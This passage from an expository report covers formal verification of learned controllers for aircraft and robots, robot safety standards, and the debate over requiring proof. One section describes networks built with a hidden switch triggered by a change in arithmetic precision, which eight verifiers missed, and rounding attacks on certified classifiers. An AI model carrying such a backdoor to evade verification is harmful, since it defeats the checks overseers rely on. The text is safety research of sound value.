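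A verifier cannot feasibly cover all possible images. An image of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 shades of grey can take about 10³⁰⁸ forms, nearly all of them noise. The verifier needs a description of the relevant images, such as those that could show a runway from a given position. The verifier can cover small changes to every pixel of one photograph, but a skid mark or a low sun changes some pixels too much to fall within that range.

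If the scene is simple enough, geometry can provide the description. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) studied a network that lands an aircraft using a camera. They reduced the runway to two straight edges and the image to 16 by 16 pixels, each on if an edge crosses it and off otherwise. An ideal pinhole camera shows a point x metres to the side and z metres ahead at a position proportional to x/z. A ReLU network can't divide exactly, so they described the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway appear in the image. This let them write the rest of the camera as a second ReLU network, with weights set by hand, and connect it to the controller, so that an ordinary verifier can analyse the combined network.

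Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the controller is safe and that verification took an average of 76 seconds for each region of the state space. Their proof needs no sample images, but it applies to a noiseless camera and a world that contains only two lines.

### Learned image generators

For more realistic scenes, researchers train a network to imitate the camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to a network, often called TaxiNet, that steers a taxiing aircraft. TaxiNet takes an 8-by-16-pixel image and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ.

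Katz and colleagues trained an image generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. The generator takes p, θ and two extra numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. They connected it to TaxiNet to form one network with four inputs instead of 128. They then divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. This proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, pointing within 10 degrees of straight ahead, reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

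The theorem covers every image the generator can produce. The generator often produced images with visible defects at the extremes of the two extra numbers, so Katz and colleagues cut the range of those numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, which also narrowed the theorem. They then measured how far each training picture was from the nearest image the generator could produce. This is a sensible check, but all the pictures came from one 200-metre stretch of simulated runway, and they left other weather and times of day to future work.

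Later research has made such proofs tighter. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) analyses several steps of the loop together, which preserves more of the connection between them. On the taxiing problem with larger cells, this gave a proof with two steps at a time but failed with one. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues removed the extra numbers, so each state produces exactly one image. Since most pixels don't affect the controller's command, they also trained the generator to produce images that lead to the same command as the real pictures. Their bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from the older kind of generator. But with only one image per state, the proof can't cover changes in lighting.

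*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the variation but ties it to physical quantities such as lighting, so readers can tell which conditions a proof covers. Its main test is a simulated car that has to stop before an obstacle, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. The paper divides the car's distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With greyscale images and an older generator, it proves 6,536 cells safe and finds a failure in each of the other 3,464. The previous method had left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. The car would hit the obstacle even under full braking from about 32 per cent of all the starting states, so most of the failures are not evidence against the network.

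The greyscale analysis took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor, for a system with only two state variables. With colour images and the new generator, Akinwande and colleagues settled just over 80 per cent of the cells in 550 hours. To do so, they replaced the benchmark's attention-based perception network with a convolutional one, which is easier to bound. In about 10 hours each, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network was harder to verify but more than twice as accurate at judging distance.

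All the images came from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

### Measured error bounds

Another approach replaces the images in the proof with a bound on the perception network's error. Engineers measure how wrong the network's estimates are, then prove the control loop safe for every error up to that size. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies such bounds, called perception contracts, to automatic landing.

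Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that researchers have tested both learned generators and such simplified models of perception only on samples. Suppose 3,000 test images show no distance error above 10 centimetres. By the 3/n rule, larger errors could still occur in 0.1 per cent of images, or one every 50 seconds at 20 images a second. If the test images were all taken in daylight, they don't show how large the error is at dusk. The combined guarantee is therefore statistical, even though the closed-loop part is proved.

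### Requirements that are hard to write down

Many safety rules are easy to state precisely. Signal temporal logic, which Manganaris and colleagues describe, builds them from thresholds on quantities that can be calculated from the robot's state, and adds time limits. "Always stay half a metre away" becomes □(distance ≥ 0.5). A rule for a gripper might be

□(F ≥ 150 ⇒ ◇[0, 0.5] F ≤ 50)

which means that whenever the force F reaches 150 newtons, it must fall to 50 or less within half a second. The logic also measures how well a run satisfies a rule. A robot that never came closer than 0.7 metres kept the distance rule with 0.2 metres to spare.

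Suppose a robot has to help someone out of bed without harming them. The distance rule forbids the task. A limit of 150 newtons lets the robot support about 15 kilograms, so it couldn't catch an adult who starts to fall. A limit high enough for that might let the robot break a frail person's rib, and the safe force depends on where the robot is holding them and how strong their bones are. If the robot stops halfway, it may leave the person unable to stand up or sit down. An upper limit on force also doesn't require the robot to help, since a robot that never moves satisfies it.

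A robot can't calculate harm from its state. Designers could train a network to recognise pain in someone's face and set a threshold on its output, but the proof would then depend on whether the network recognises pain correctly, which is the same problem as with cameras.

Requirements for even much simpler tasks can have gaps. Santa Cruz and Shoukry give two illustrative formulas for a correct landing. One requires the aircraft to reach zero altitude at zero pitch at some point, and the other requires it never to pass the end of the runway. An aircraft that came down in a field beside the runway could satisfy both. In their model, zero pitch also means that the aircraft isn't descending, but a real aircraft can hit the ground hard with its nose level. A requirement can therefore seem complete because the model leaves out failures that the requirement should exclude. Similarly, none of the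 ten properties that researchers first checked on the ACAS Xu networks ruled out a collision.

Sometimes designers can add the missing requirement. Geng and colleagues require their simulated car to stop within a certain distance of the vehicle ahead without hitting it, so a car that stops far too early fails. For the patient, changing the task may be better. If the robot only holds out a handle for the person to pull on, the designers can require that the handle move less than a centimetre under a pull of 800 newtons. Nurses and patients would still have to find out whether such a handle helps.

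### Late commands and rounded numbers

Even if the model and specification are right, the controller running on the robot may differ from the one in the proof, for example in its timing. If a braking command arrives a tenth of a second later than M allows, a cart moving at 2 m/s travels another 20 centimetres before it starts to brake. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) treats such delays as a separate source of error, alongside physics and sensing, and recommends that researchers publish the full distribution of delays. Designers can then include the longest delay they will allow in M and have the robot stop if a command takes longer.

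Rounding can also keep a valid proof from protecting the real robot. Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers store them with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes out as 0. The answer is 1 in 64 bits, or in either format if the computer subtracts before it adds.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) used rounding errors to defeat networks that classify small images. The verifier MIPVerify had certified that changing an image by less than a set amount would not alter the network's answer. Jia and Rinard darkened each image until the verifier could only just certify it, used the verifier to find the most dangerous permitted change, and then added tiny random changes to try to make the real program give a different answer. They tried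 64 images on five implementations of the arithmetic and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The implementation with the largest rounding errors, a fast method for graphics processors, accounted for 32 of the successes.

These images were chosen to lie at the edge of what the verifier would certify. An error in the seventh digit is unlikely to make a cart with 10 centimetres to spare hit a wall. However, Jia and Rinard warn against relying on a small margin, because the network's supplier can design it to magnify rounding errors.

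In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks of this kind. They hid a sum like the one above inside a network that reads handwritten digits and used its result as a switch. One such network was right 98.11 per cent of the time in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. All eight verifiers they tested missed a switch triggered by a precision different from the verifier's own. A company could miss such a switch too if it verified a supplier's network on a workstation and then ran it on a robot's lower-precision chip.

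One remedy is to analyse the exact arithmetic the robot will use, including the order of additions. Szász and colleagues expect this to be practical only if the robot's computer always adds in the same order, which fast parallel hardware often doesn't. Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting the network to coarsely spaced numbers, so that rounding removes any difference between the verifier's result and the robot's. Researchers know less about training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

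### Faults in the verifiers

A verifier is itself a complicated program and can have errors. In the 2023 edition of the VNN-COMP competition, the verifier Marabou reported proving every problem in a set of vision transformers. The organisers later found that these results were unsound because of how Marabou used an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, point out that such errors are hard to notice when no other tool can find a counterexample.

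Zhou and colleagues therefore planted counterexamples. They trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and right answers around them, so that the usual searches would miss the errors. Any verifier that certified one of the 206 planted cases had to be faulty. The test exposed bugs in three leading tools, including α,β-CROWN. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a set of such problems for the 2025 competition.

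A counterexample is much easier to check than a proof, because anyone can run the network on it. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition required tools to supply the counterexamples they found, which helps settle disagreements between tools. When a tool returns "verified", there is usually nothing comparable to check. Some verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check, but Zhou and colleagues note that each method for doing this works only with the verifier it was built for.

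### What a faster computer would fix

Unlimited computing power would settle the remaining cells of the colour braking problem. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the whole problem would take about 3,600 hours, so ordinary computing resources may be enough. More computing power or better algorithms could also let Verisig handle a full laser scan of 1,081 rays, up from its limit of about 40 in 2019. Engineers could catch faulty verifiers by requiring checkable proofs, and they can deal with rounding by choosing simpler arithmetic.

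The same computer would instantly confirm that the cart can stop within 1 metre on a dry floor, but the cart would still hit the wall on a wet one. The proof fails there because a measurement is missing, and engineers can often get one by testing the brakes, photographing the runway at dusk or recording which surfaces reflect a laser. An engineer could even tell apart the two earlier robots that behaved identically under one controller by varying the commands, if it was safe to do so.

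Engineers can only measure floors and people they have already encountered, so a bound based on those measurements is a prediction about the next ones. Before anyone can write the specification, the patient and the people caring for them also have to decide how much bruising the patient should accept in return for a lower risk of falling, because measurements can't settle that.

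## What certifiers of robots accept as evidence

Certifiers ask for an argument that a machine's remaining risk is acceptable, and they accept calculations, tests and inspections as support for it. They do not require proofs about floors, cameras or people. For most robots sold today, the argument does not cover the learned controller.

### From a hazard to a certificate

Suppose a company wants to sell the cart as a delivery robot for hospitals. The details differ between industries, but the work usually goes like this:

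1. Engineers list the ways the cart could hurt someone, such as hitting a patient, trapping a foot against a door frame or catching fire while charging. This is the hazard analysis.
2. They remove the hazards they can by making the cart lighter, slower or rounder. For the rest they add safety functions, such as stopping when a laser scanner detects a person.
3. They decide how rarely each safety function may fail.
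4. They collect evidence that the finished cart meets these targets.
5. Someone outside the design team checks the work. For some products the law requires an outside organisation to do it.

The safety case connects these pieces. Its top claim might be that the cart is acceptably safe in the corridors of a particular hospital, and each claim below it must be supported by evidence or further claims. Makers of ordinary machinery often keep the same material in a technical file without calling it a safety case.

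### Performance level d

The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 rates safety functions by performance level, from a to e. Engineers determine the required level from how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. For example, a robot cart in a corridor could break an elderly patient's hip, and people are in the corridor all day, but most of them can step aside. The safety function therefore requires level d. If people couldn't step aside, it would require level e.

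Level d allows between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. At the upper limit, one cart would run for an average of 114 years before a dangerous failure. After such a failure the stop would no longer work, but an accident would happen only if somebody then needed it. SIL 2, the reliability level that Sun and colleagues claimed for their learned monitor, covers the same range.

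Engineers usually show by calculation that a design meets level d, because testing would take millions of hours. For example, suppose a switch that cuts the motor power fails dangerously once in 30 years on average. That is 3.8 failures per million hours, which is too many for level d. With two switches in series, either one can cut the power, and a daily self-test will nearly always catch the first failure before the second switch fails. But if one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both switches at once, such as overheating, the pair fails 0.19 times per million hours. This meets level d, and almost all the remaining risk comes from these shared causes.

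The calculation works because manufacturers know how often switches wear out. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards control how engineers write it, through precise requirements, reviews, restricted programming languages and tests. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends formal proof of software at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4. It also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults from SIL 2 upwards. Neither the calculation nor the controls on writing software suit a neural network, because it has no wear rates and nobody wrote its weights to meet a requirement.

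Even level d permits some failures in a large fleet. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection that manufacturers will ship about 82,000 humanoids this year, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. If each of the 82,000 worked 2,000 hours a year and had one safety function at level d, that function would fail dangerously between 16 and 164 times a year across the fleet.

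### Leaving the learned controller out

An industrial robot arm can meet level d while a vision-language-action model decides how it moves. A separate safety controller reads the joint positions through two channels and calculates the arm's speed. The controller stops the arm if the speed exceeds a fixed limit or the channels disagree. Other safety functions keep the arm inside a fixed volume, or stop it when a scanner detects someone approaching.

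If the arm takes half a second to stop after the scanner detects a person, someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 metres. Engineers therefore set the edge of the protected zone at least 0.8 metres beyond the arm's reach, plus an allowance for a person leaning in. This is a form of run-time enforcement whose parts are simple enough to certify. The calculation does not depend on the network's failure rate, so the network can be allowed to issue any command.

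ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, is built around safety functions of this kind. Its 2011 edition required performance level d by default, with a two-channel design in which no single fault disables the safety function. According to OEM Magazine, the 2025 edition makes explicit the functional safety requirements that were previously implied. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the integrators who build robots into a workplace.

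The division matters because ISO (2025) treats the robot in Part 1 as an incomplete machine. An arm that is harmless when it holds a sponge can be dangerous when it holds a knife, so the integrator has to analyse the actual job. This assumes the job is fixed, but a robot that takes spoken instructions may be given both the sponge and the knife on the same day. Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, argues more broadly that existing frameworks suit deterministic systems in controlled places, whereas the new robots make decisions in changing ones.

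### Which rules mention proof

None of the main rules for robots requires a formal proof about a learned controller. Some were still drafts in June 2026, when ISO's catalogue listed the standard for balancing robots as a committee draft and the new edition of the service-robot standard as a final draft awaiting approval. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a guide for *Robot Magazine*, reported that neither had been published.

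| Rule | What it covers | Status | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their workplaces | Published February 2025 | Not required; can support claims about safety software |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | 2014 edition published; successor unpublished in September 2026 | Not required; can support claims about safety software |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industrial workplaces | Unpublished in September 2026 | Absent from the published scope |
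| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, mainly road vehicles | Third edition, 2023 | Allowed as one kind of evidence |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Most machinery sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Not required; allowed as evidence |
| DO-333 | Aircraft software | Published 2011 | Allowed in place of some reviews and tests |

The new ISO 13482 will cover robots in personal and commercial use, including the conditions under which they may touch people. The narrower ISO 25785-1 applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access, and it does not cover household robots, robots under continuous human control, or loads such as molten metal or acids. According to its scope, the robots it covers could become unstable without power, a problem Ding and colleagues call the fail-passive gap. A companion draft for other industrial mobile robots excludes balancing robots.

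The standard that applies to a robot depends on where it works. Le Fil Robotique points out that the same humanoid may fall under one standard on a production line and another as a service robot, so a buyer has to decide how the robot will be used before asking whether it complies.

### Safety functions that evolve

The EU's Machinery Regulation comes closest to a special rule for learned safety functions. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that a third party must assess. These include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in.

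The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) gives the criteria for adding a category to this list. The product must present a serious inherent risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Both of these further conditions fit learned safety functions well. The outside body can accept a proof as evidence, but it doesn't have to ask for one.

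It is unclear which systems count as self-evolving. Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance blog, notes that the regulation doesn't define the term technically. The blog asks whether it covers networks whose weights stay fixed after training, which most robots run, or only systems that keep learning after deployment. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, quotes a safety requirement in the regulation that manufacturers consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its lifecycle. That wording fits a system that keeps learning better than a fixed one. But the narrower reading would let a manufacturer avoid this route to outside assessment by freezing a network, even one that had never been reliable.

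The other uncertainty is which networks perform a safety function. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. A network that plans the cart's route probably doesn't perform one, while a network that detects people and triggers the brakes does. A humanoid's learned balance controller arguably does too, because the robot needs it to stop safely as well as to walk.

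A software update that the manufacturer had not planned counts as a "substantial modification" if it creates or increases a risk and the machine then needs new guards or stability measures. Installing new weights for a vision-language-action model could qualify, even though the update itself changes no hardware.

Until this year, the EU's AI Act was going to add requirements on data, cybersecurity and quality management. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members gave final approval in June to changes meant to avoid overlapping rules for machinery. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) explains that AI safety components in machinery are no longer directly subject to the Act's high-risk rules, and that the European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent rules into the Machinery Regulation.

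Ståhl and Romani, writing for Europe's trade unions, describe a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the network was at fault. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani reasonably object that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee. Supporters of the change can reply that manufacturers shouldn't have to satisfy two overlapping laws, although Ståhl and Romani say the Act already had ways to avoid duplication.

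### The safety case for ACAS II

ACAS II, the collision-avoidance system that most aircraft in Europe must carry, shows that certifiers can accept a good safety case without a proof. It advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Unlike the neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu, it uses hand-written rules.

Nobody could test the collision-avoidance system by putting airliners on collision courses, so the analysts whose study Tedrake quotes used a radar-based model of encounters to calculate a risk ratio. This is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes nine collisions in ten. The risk with the system must include any collisions it causes by moving aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other.

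The analysts also calculated ratios for pilots who didn't respond ideally. They then combined the results in an event tree, a diagram that gives a probability to each thing that could go right or wrong. With invented numbers, suppose the logic leaves 5 per cent of the risk when everything works. In one encounter in ten the system can't track the other aircraft, and in one in ten the pilot ignores the advice. Everything works in 81 per cent of encounters, and the system does nothing in the other 19 per cent. The overall ratio is

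0.81 × 0.05 + 0.19 × 1 = 0.23

A proof that the logic never fails would lower this figure only to 0.19. In this example, training pilots would do more for safety than proving the software correct.

An event tree can include the possibility that pilots don't follow the collision avoidance system's advice, which a proof about the system's logic leaves out. This happened on 1 July 2002, when a passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had the system, and it gave the two crews compatible advice. The cargo crew descended as advised, but the passenger crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, although the system's advice was to climb.

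UL 4600 requires developers of autonomous products to write a safety case. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer has to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It sets no pass mark or required number of test miles. An independent assessor checks the safety case. The developer also has to keep measuring whether the assumptions in the safety case hold after release, which would matter for a robot whose floors and users change.

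The flexibility is also a weakness, because people who already believe that a machine is safe can write a persuasive case for it. A Royal Air Force Nimrod had a recent safety case when a fire destroyed it over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger, and that the people responsible for the actual one had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

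### Proof in place of tests

Aviation has gone further than robotics in accepting formal proof. Regulators typically require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't confirm a rate that low, so the software standard DO-178C sets no failure rate for programs. Instead, it grades them from A to E by the worst harm they could cause, with A the most severe, and requires stricter development for more severe grades. At level A, engineers trace every piece of code to a requirement, and their tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

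DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with mathematical analysis, provided they justify that the method is sound and state every assumption. They still have to test the program on the real aircraft computer, which partly answers James Fetzer's objection about hardware. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual A380 software components with proofs under the rules that came before DO-333.

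DO-178C is a poor fit for neural networks. The program that runs a ReLU network is a short loop of multiplications and comparisons, so a few inputs can execute every line without showing how the network behaves on other inputs. The weights determine that behaviour, and an engineer can't trace an individual weight to a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing a replacement for these steps. In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that the data cover those conditions, check the trained network, and check it again once it runs on the aircraft's hardware. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In a joint project published in 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical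 bearing. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI.

The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap in 2024 for developing assurance methods. It separates systems that stay fixed after training from systems that keep learning in service, and it recommends starting with lower-risk applications. It doesn't give manufacturers a finished route to approval.

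### Humanoids in late 2026

China has moved fastest on standards specific to humanoids. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that China's market regulator recently approved six of them, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general rules, perception, planning, motion control, manipulation and simulation testing. The perception standard is a recommended one, so it isn't binding in itself.

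*Beijing Daily*'s *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives some of the thresholds. A robot should update its measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second and walk stably at 1 m/s or more on flat ground. It should pick up rigid objects with one arm in at least 90 per cent of attempts, and soft or fragile ones in at least 85 per cent. E Lei, who works on standards at the Beijing humanoid robot centre that led the motion-control part, describes the figures as minimum requirements.

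These mostly measure competence rather than safety. The recommended speed limit of 0.5 m/s near people is closer to a safety rule. A 40-kilogram robot walking at that speed has 5 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 20 joules at 1 m/s. But if the same robot falls and its centre of mass drops half a metre, it releases about 200 joules, however slowly it was walking.

Mandatory rules are at an earlier stage. On 2 December, China's industry ministry proposed writing nine compulsory national standards and opened the plan to public comment until 9 December (MIIT, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). The standards include mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design, according to a Xinhua report of the same day. The ethics standard would require a humanoid to keep reminding people that it is a robot, get active consent before intimate contact, and have a single control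 that turns off its emotional mode.

Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a longer programme from the ministry, a draft guideline open for comment until 23 September that aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028 and more than 200 companies applying them. The draft says the industry urgently needs common terms, interfaces and test methods, and it calls for agreed ways to grade what a humanoid can do. Xinhua notes that reflections and dust can disrupt perception in factories, much as shiny surfaces did for the verified racing car.

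A lack of standards can also keep robots out of places where they would be useful. An earlier Xinhua report, from June, describes this lack as a bottleneck for humanoids in electrical substations, where wheeled robots can't reach about 30 per cent of the inspection points. Among other difficulties, operators there are reportedly afraid to use humanoids. The ministry hopes that common requirements and test methods will help.

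In Europe, the law will take effect before the standards meant to help manufacturers comply with it are published. A guide summarised by Le Fil Robotique examined five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots and found that none had been published. Manufacturers can still sell a humanoid after 20 January, but they will have to build more of the safety argument themselves. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards or cybersecurity.

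The gap is largest for robots in homes. Aaron Prather, who directs robotics at the standards organisation ASTM International, told the New York Times (reprinted in The Star as *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*) that humanoids aren't inherently unsafe but need clear guidelines, particularly outside places where people are trained to work beside them. He called robots entering homes "new territory", especially when someone is operating them remotely. The same article reports that 1X Technologies was offering a home humanoid for $20,000, with employees who would control it remotely when it couldn't do a task itself. The draft standard for balancing robots excludes this robot both because it works in a home and because a person may be controlling it.

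## Should proof be a condition of deployment?

Certifiers accept formal proofs as evidence, but none of the main rules for robots requires one. People who argue about whether the law should require proof often have different requirements in mind. For the hospital delivery cart, a law could ask the manufacturer for any of these:

| Requirement | What the manufacturer would have to show |
|---|---|
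| Proof for the whole robot | The network, sensors and brakes together never cause a collision, in any conditions the model covers |
| Proof for a safety component | The safety filter always brakes in time, whatever the network commands |
| A quantified bound of any kind | Dangerous failures are rarer than a stated rate, according to a proof, a calculation or trials |
| A safety case | The remaining risk is acceptable, with proof as one optional kind of evidence |

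If deployment required a proof covering the whole robot, a robot run by a vision-language-action model could not qualify today. For comparison, the closed-loop systems in the 2026 verification competition had at most 12 state variables. Many industrial arms could meet a narrower requirement for a proved safety component, because their safety controllers are simple and separate from the neural network.

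### The argument for proof

Robots can cause irreversible harm, so their makers can't rely on the usual software practice of releasing a product early and fixing the faults users find.

Testing also misses rare failures, and a clean record can become outdated. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. Once other drivers are used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the test record would then no longer reflect the traffic the car faces.

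Rare failures matter more when the same network is copied onto many robots. Suppose a company tests 100 robots for a month, eight hours a day, without an accident. By the 3/n rule, the accident rate over those 24,000 hours could still be as high as one every 8,000 hours. If the company then sells 10,000 robots that work the same hours, that rate would mean ten accidents a day. The accidents would also have a common cause. A nurse who lifts patients badly injures only their own patients, but the same flaw in a network would be present in every hospital that uses it, and a faulty update can introduce it everywhere overnight. But one proof about a network can cover every copy, so its cost per robot falls as the fleet grows.

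These premises are good reasons to require strong evidence before release. Whether that evidence has to be a proof depends on what proofs can cover and what other evidence is available.

### Guaranteed safe AI

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", by Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, makes the best-known case for requiring more than tests. It argues that because aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass strict certification, equally dangerous AI systems should meet standards at least as strict. Above some threshold of risk, developers themselves would have to demonstrate safety, and experiments alone would not be enough.

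Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, as M and W do in the guarantees described earlier. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof or a bound that anyone can audit.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none at all, to black-box simulators trained on data, to models formally derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Randomised tests reach level 3, a sound bound on the probability of failure reaches level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read reaches level 10. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. Since a probability bound can qualify, the paper supports requiring quantified bounds derived from an explicit model, rather than proof that a robot will never fail.

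The paper also compares AI with bridges. It reports that about 25 per cent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better understanding of engineering later cut the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for calculating before building, but engineers don't prove that a bridge will survive every possible load. They estimate the loads, measure the strength of the steel and add a safety margin, so the comparison also supports using a quantified bound.

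A footnote shows how uncertainty about the model could enter such a bound. Suppose a controller is provably safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The controller is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A robot that issues ten commands a second takes 288,000 steps in an eight-hour shift. If its model is wrong once in a million steps, the formula guarantees only a 75 per cent chance of a safe shift. The robot may be much safer than that, because most model errors do no harm. But a guarantee of 99.9 per cent would require an error rate, ε, of about 3.5 in a billion. By the 3/n rule, showing that would take about 24,000 hours of operation without a model error. With the proof, engineers have to test the model this thoroughly instead of the controller.

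### People in the model

One of the paper's examples is a household robot that cleans rooms, fetches things and moves safely around people. Its specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and its world model has to cover many home layouts. The example includes no formula for either. Elsewhere, Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and interpretable.

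Their solution is to allow a set of behaviours without predicting which one will occur. The earlier assumption that people walk at up to 1.6 m/s works this way. On a dry, level floor, the cart will have stopped before it and a person touch if

v²/4 + 0.8v ≤ distance between them

The first term is the cart's stopping distance, and the second is how far the person walks while the cart stops. In a crowd where people are 30 centimetres away, the cart may travel at no more than 0.34 m/s, about a fifth of the assumed walking speed. At 10 centimetres the limit is 0.12 m/s. The assumption is realistic unless someone runs, so a useful proof about people is possible, but the cart must move very slowly. A robot that has to hand someone a cup or help them out of bed can't keep any distance from them.

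### Omohundro's gatekeeper

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, goes further in a comment on fellow co-author Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). He argues that a complex system without a formal proof of its safety properties is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will probably find and exploit every weakness. He blames De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's 1979 attack on program proofs for setting computer science back by decades.

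But Omohundro doesn't expect anyone to prove much about a large network. He would put a gatekeeper between the network and the world. The network has to supply a proof with each action it proposes, and the gatekeeper, which can check proofs quickly, allows the action only if the proof is valid. For the cart, the network would propose a command together with a proof that d ≥ v²/4 will still hold at the next step. The gatekeeper is close to a safety filter, so his argument supports requiring a proved safety component. Fisher's advice to let symbolic components make the critical decisions supports the same requirement.

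The argument for requiring proof is strongest when there is an intelligent adversary, because hackers search for the one gap in a program. A small remaining failure rate may be acceptable for ordinary accidents, such as a cart braking too late at one particular speed, because nobody is searching for that speed.

### What the critics say about each premise

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticizes what he considers excessive claims for formal verification, though he says he likes the method. He maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library that about a million developers use, and he attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, but he is not an author of the paper. Andrew Dickson, whom Ammann quotes at length, makes a similar case against such claims.

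Irreversible harm makes prevention more valuable, but it doesn't make a Mars landing or a hospital corridor easier to model. In Dickson's example, the engineers of the Perseverance lander had a guarantee that bugs in its code would not make the onboard software fail. They had no proof about the physical process of landing, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer.

Hatfield-Dodds says verification tools can't rule out rare failures in a network with even a few billion parameters, because it is far too large for them. Rounding may also make proofs that treat the network's numbers as exact irrelevant to the real program. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, since the developer then has to convince people that the model matches reality. He would prefer developers to spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and explaining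 why it would or wouldn't.

He is right that rare events are easy to leave out of a model. Two of the verified racing cars kept crashing because the model left out reflections. But when the equations are known, a systematic search can find rare failures that random tests mostly miss, as it did for ACAS Xu.

Dickson also doubts that people can tell whether the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. This weakens the idea that one proof can cover a whole fleet. Ten thousand robots may run identical networks but differ in their brakes, their wear and the floors they work on. A proof for all of them has to assume the worst brakes and the most slippery floor.

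Dickson thinks rough estimates of failure rates would be a much more reasonable goal than guarantees, and Recht prefers engineering experience and pilot programmes. Both critics' arguments fit a safety case in which proof is optional and developers weigh it against other uses of their time.

### The reply to the critics

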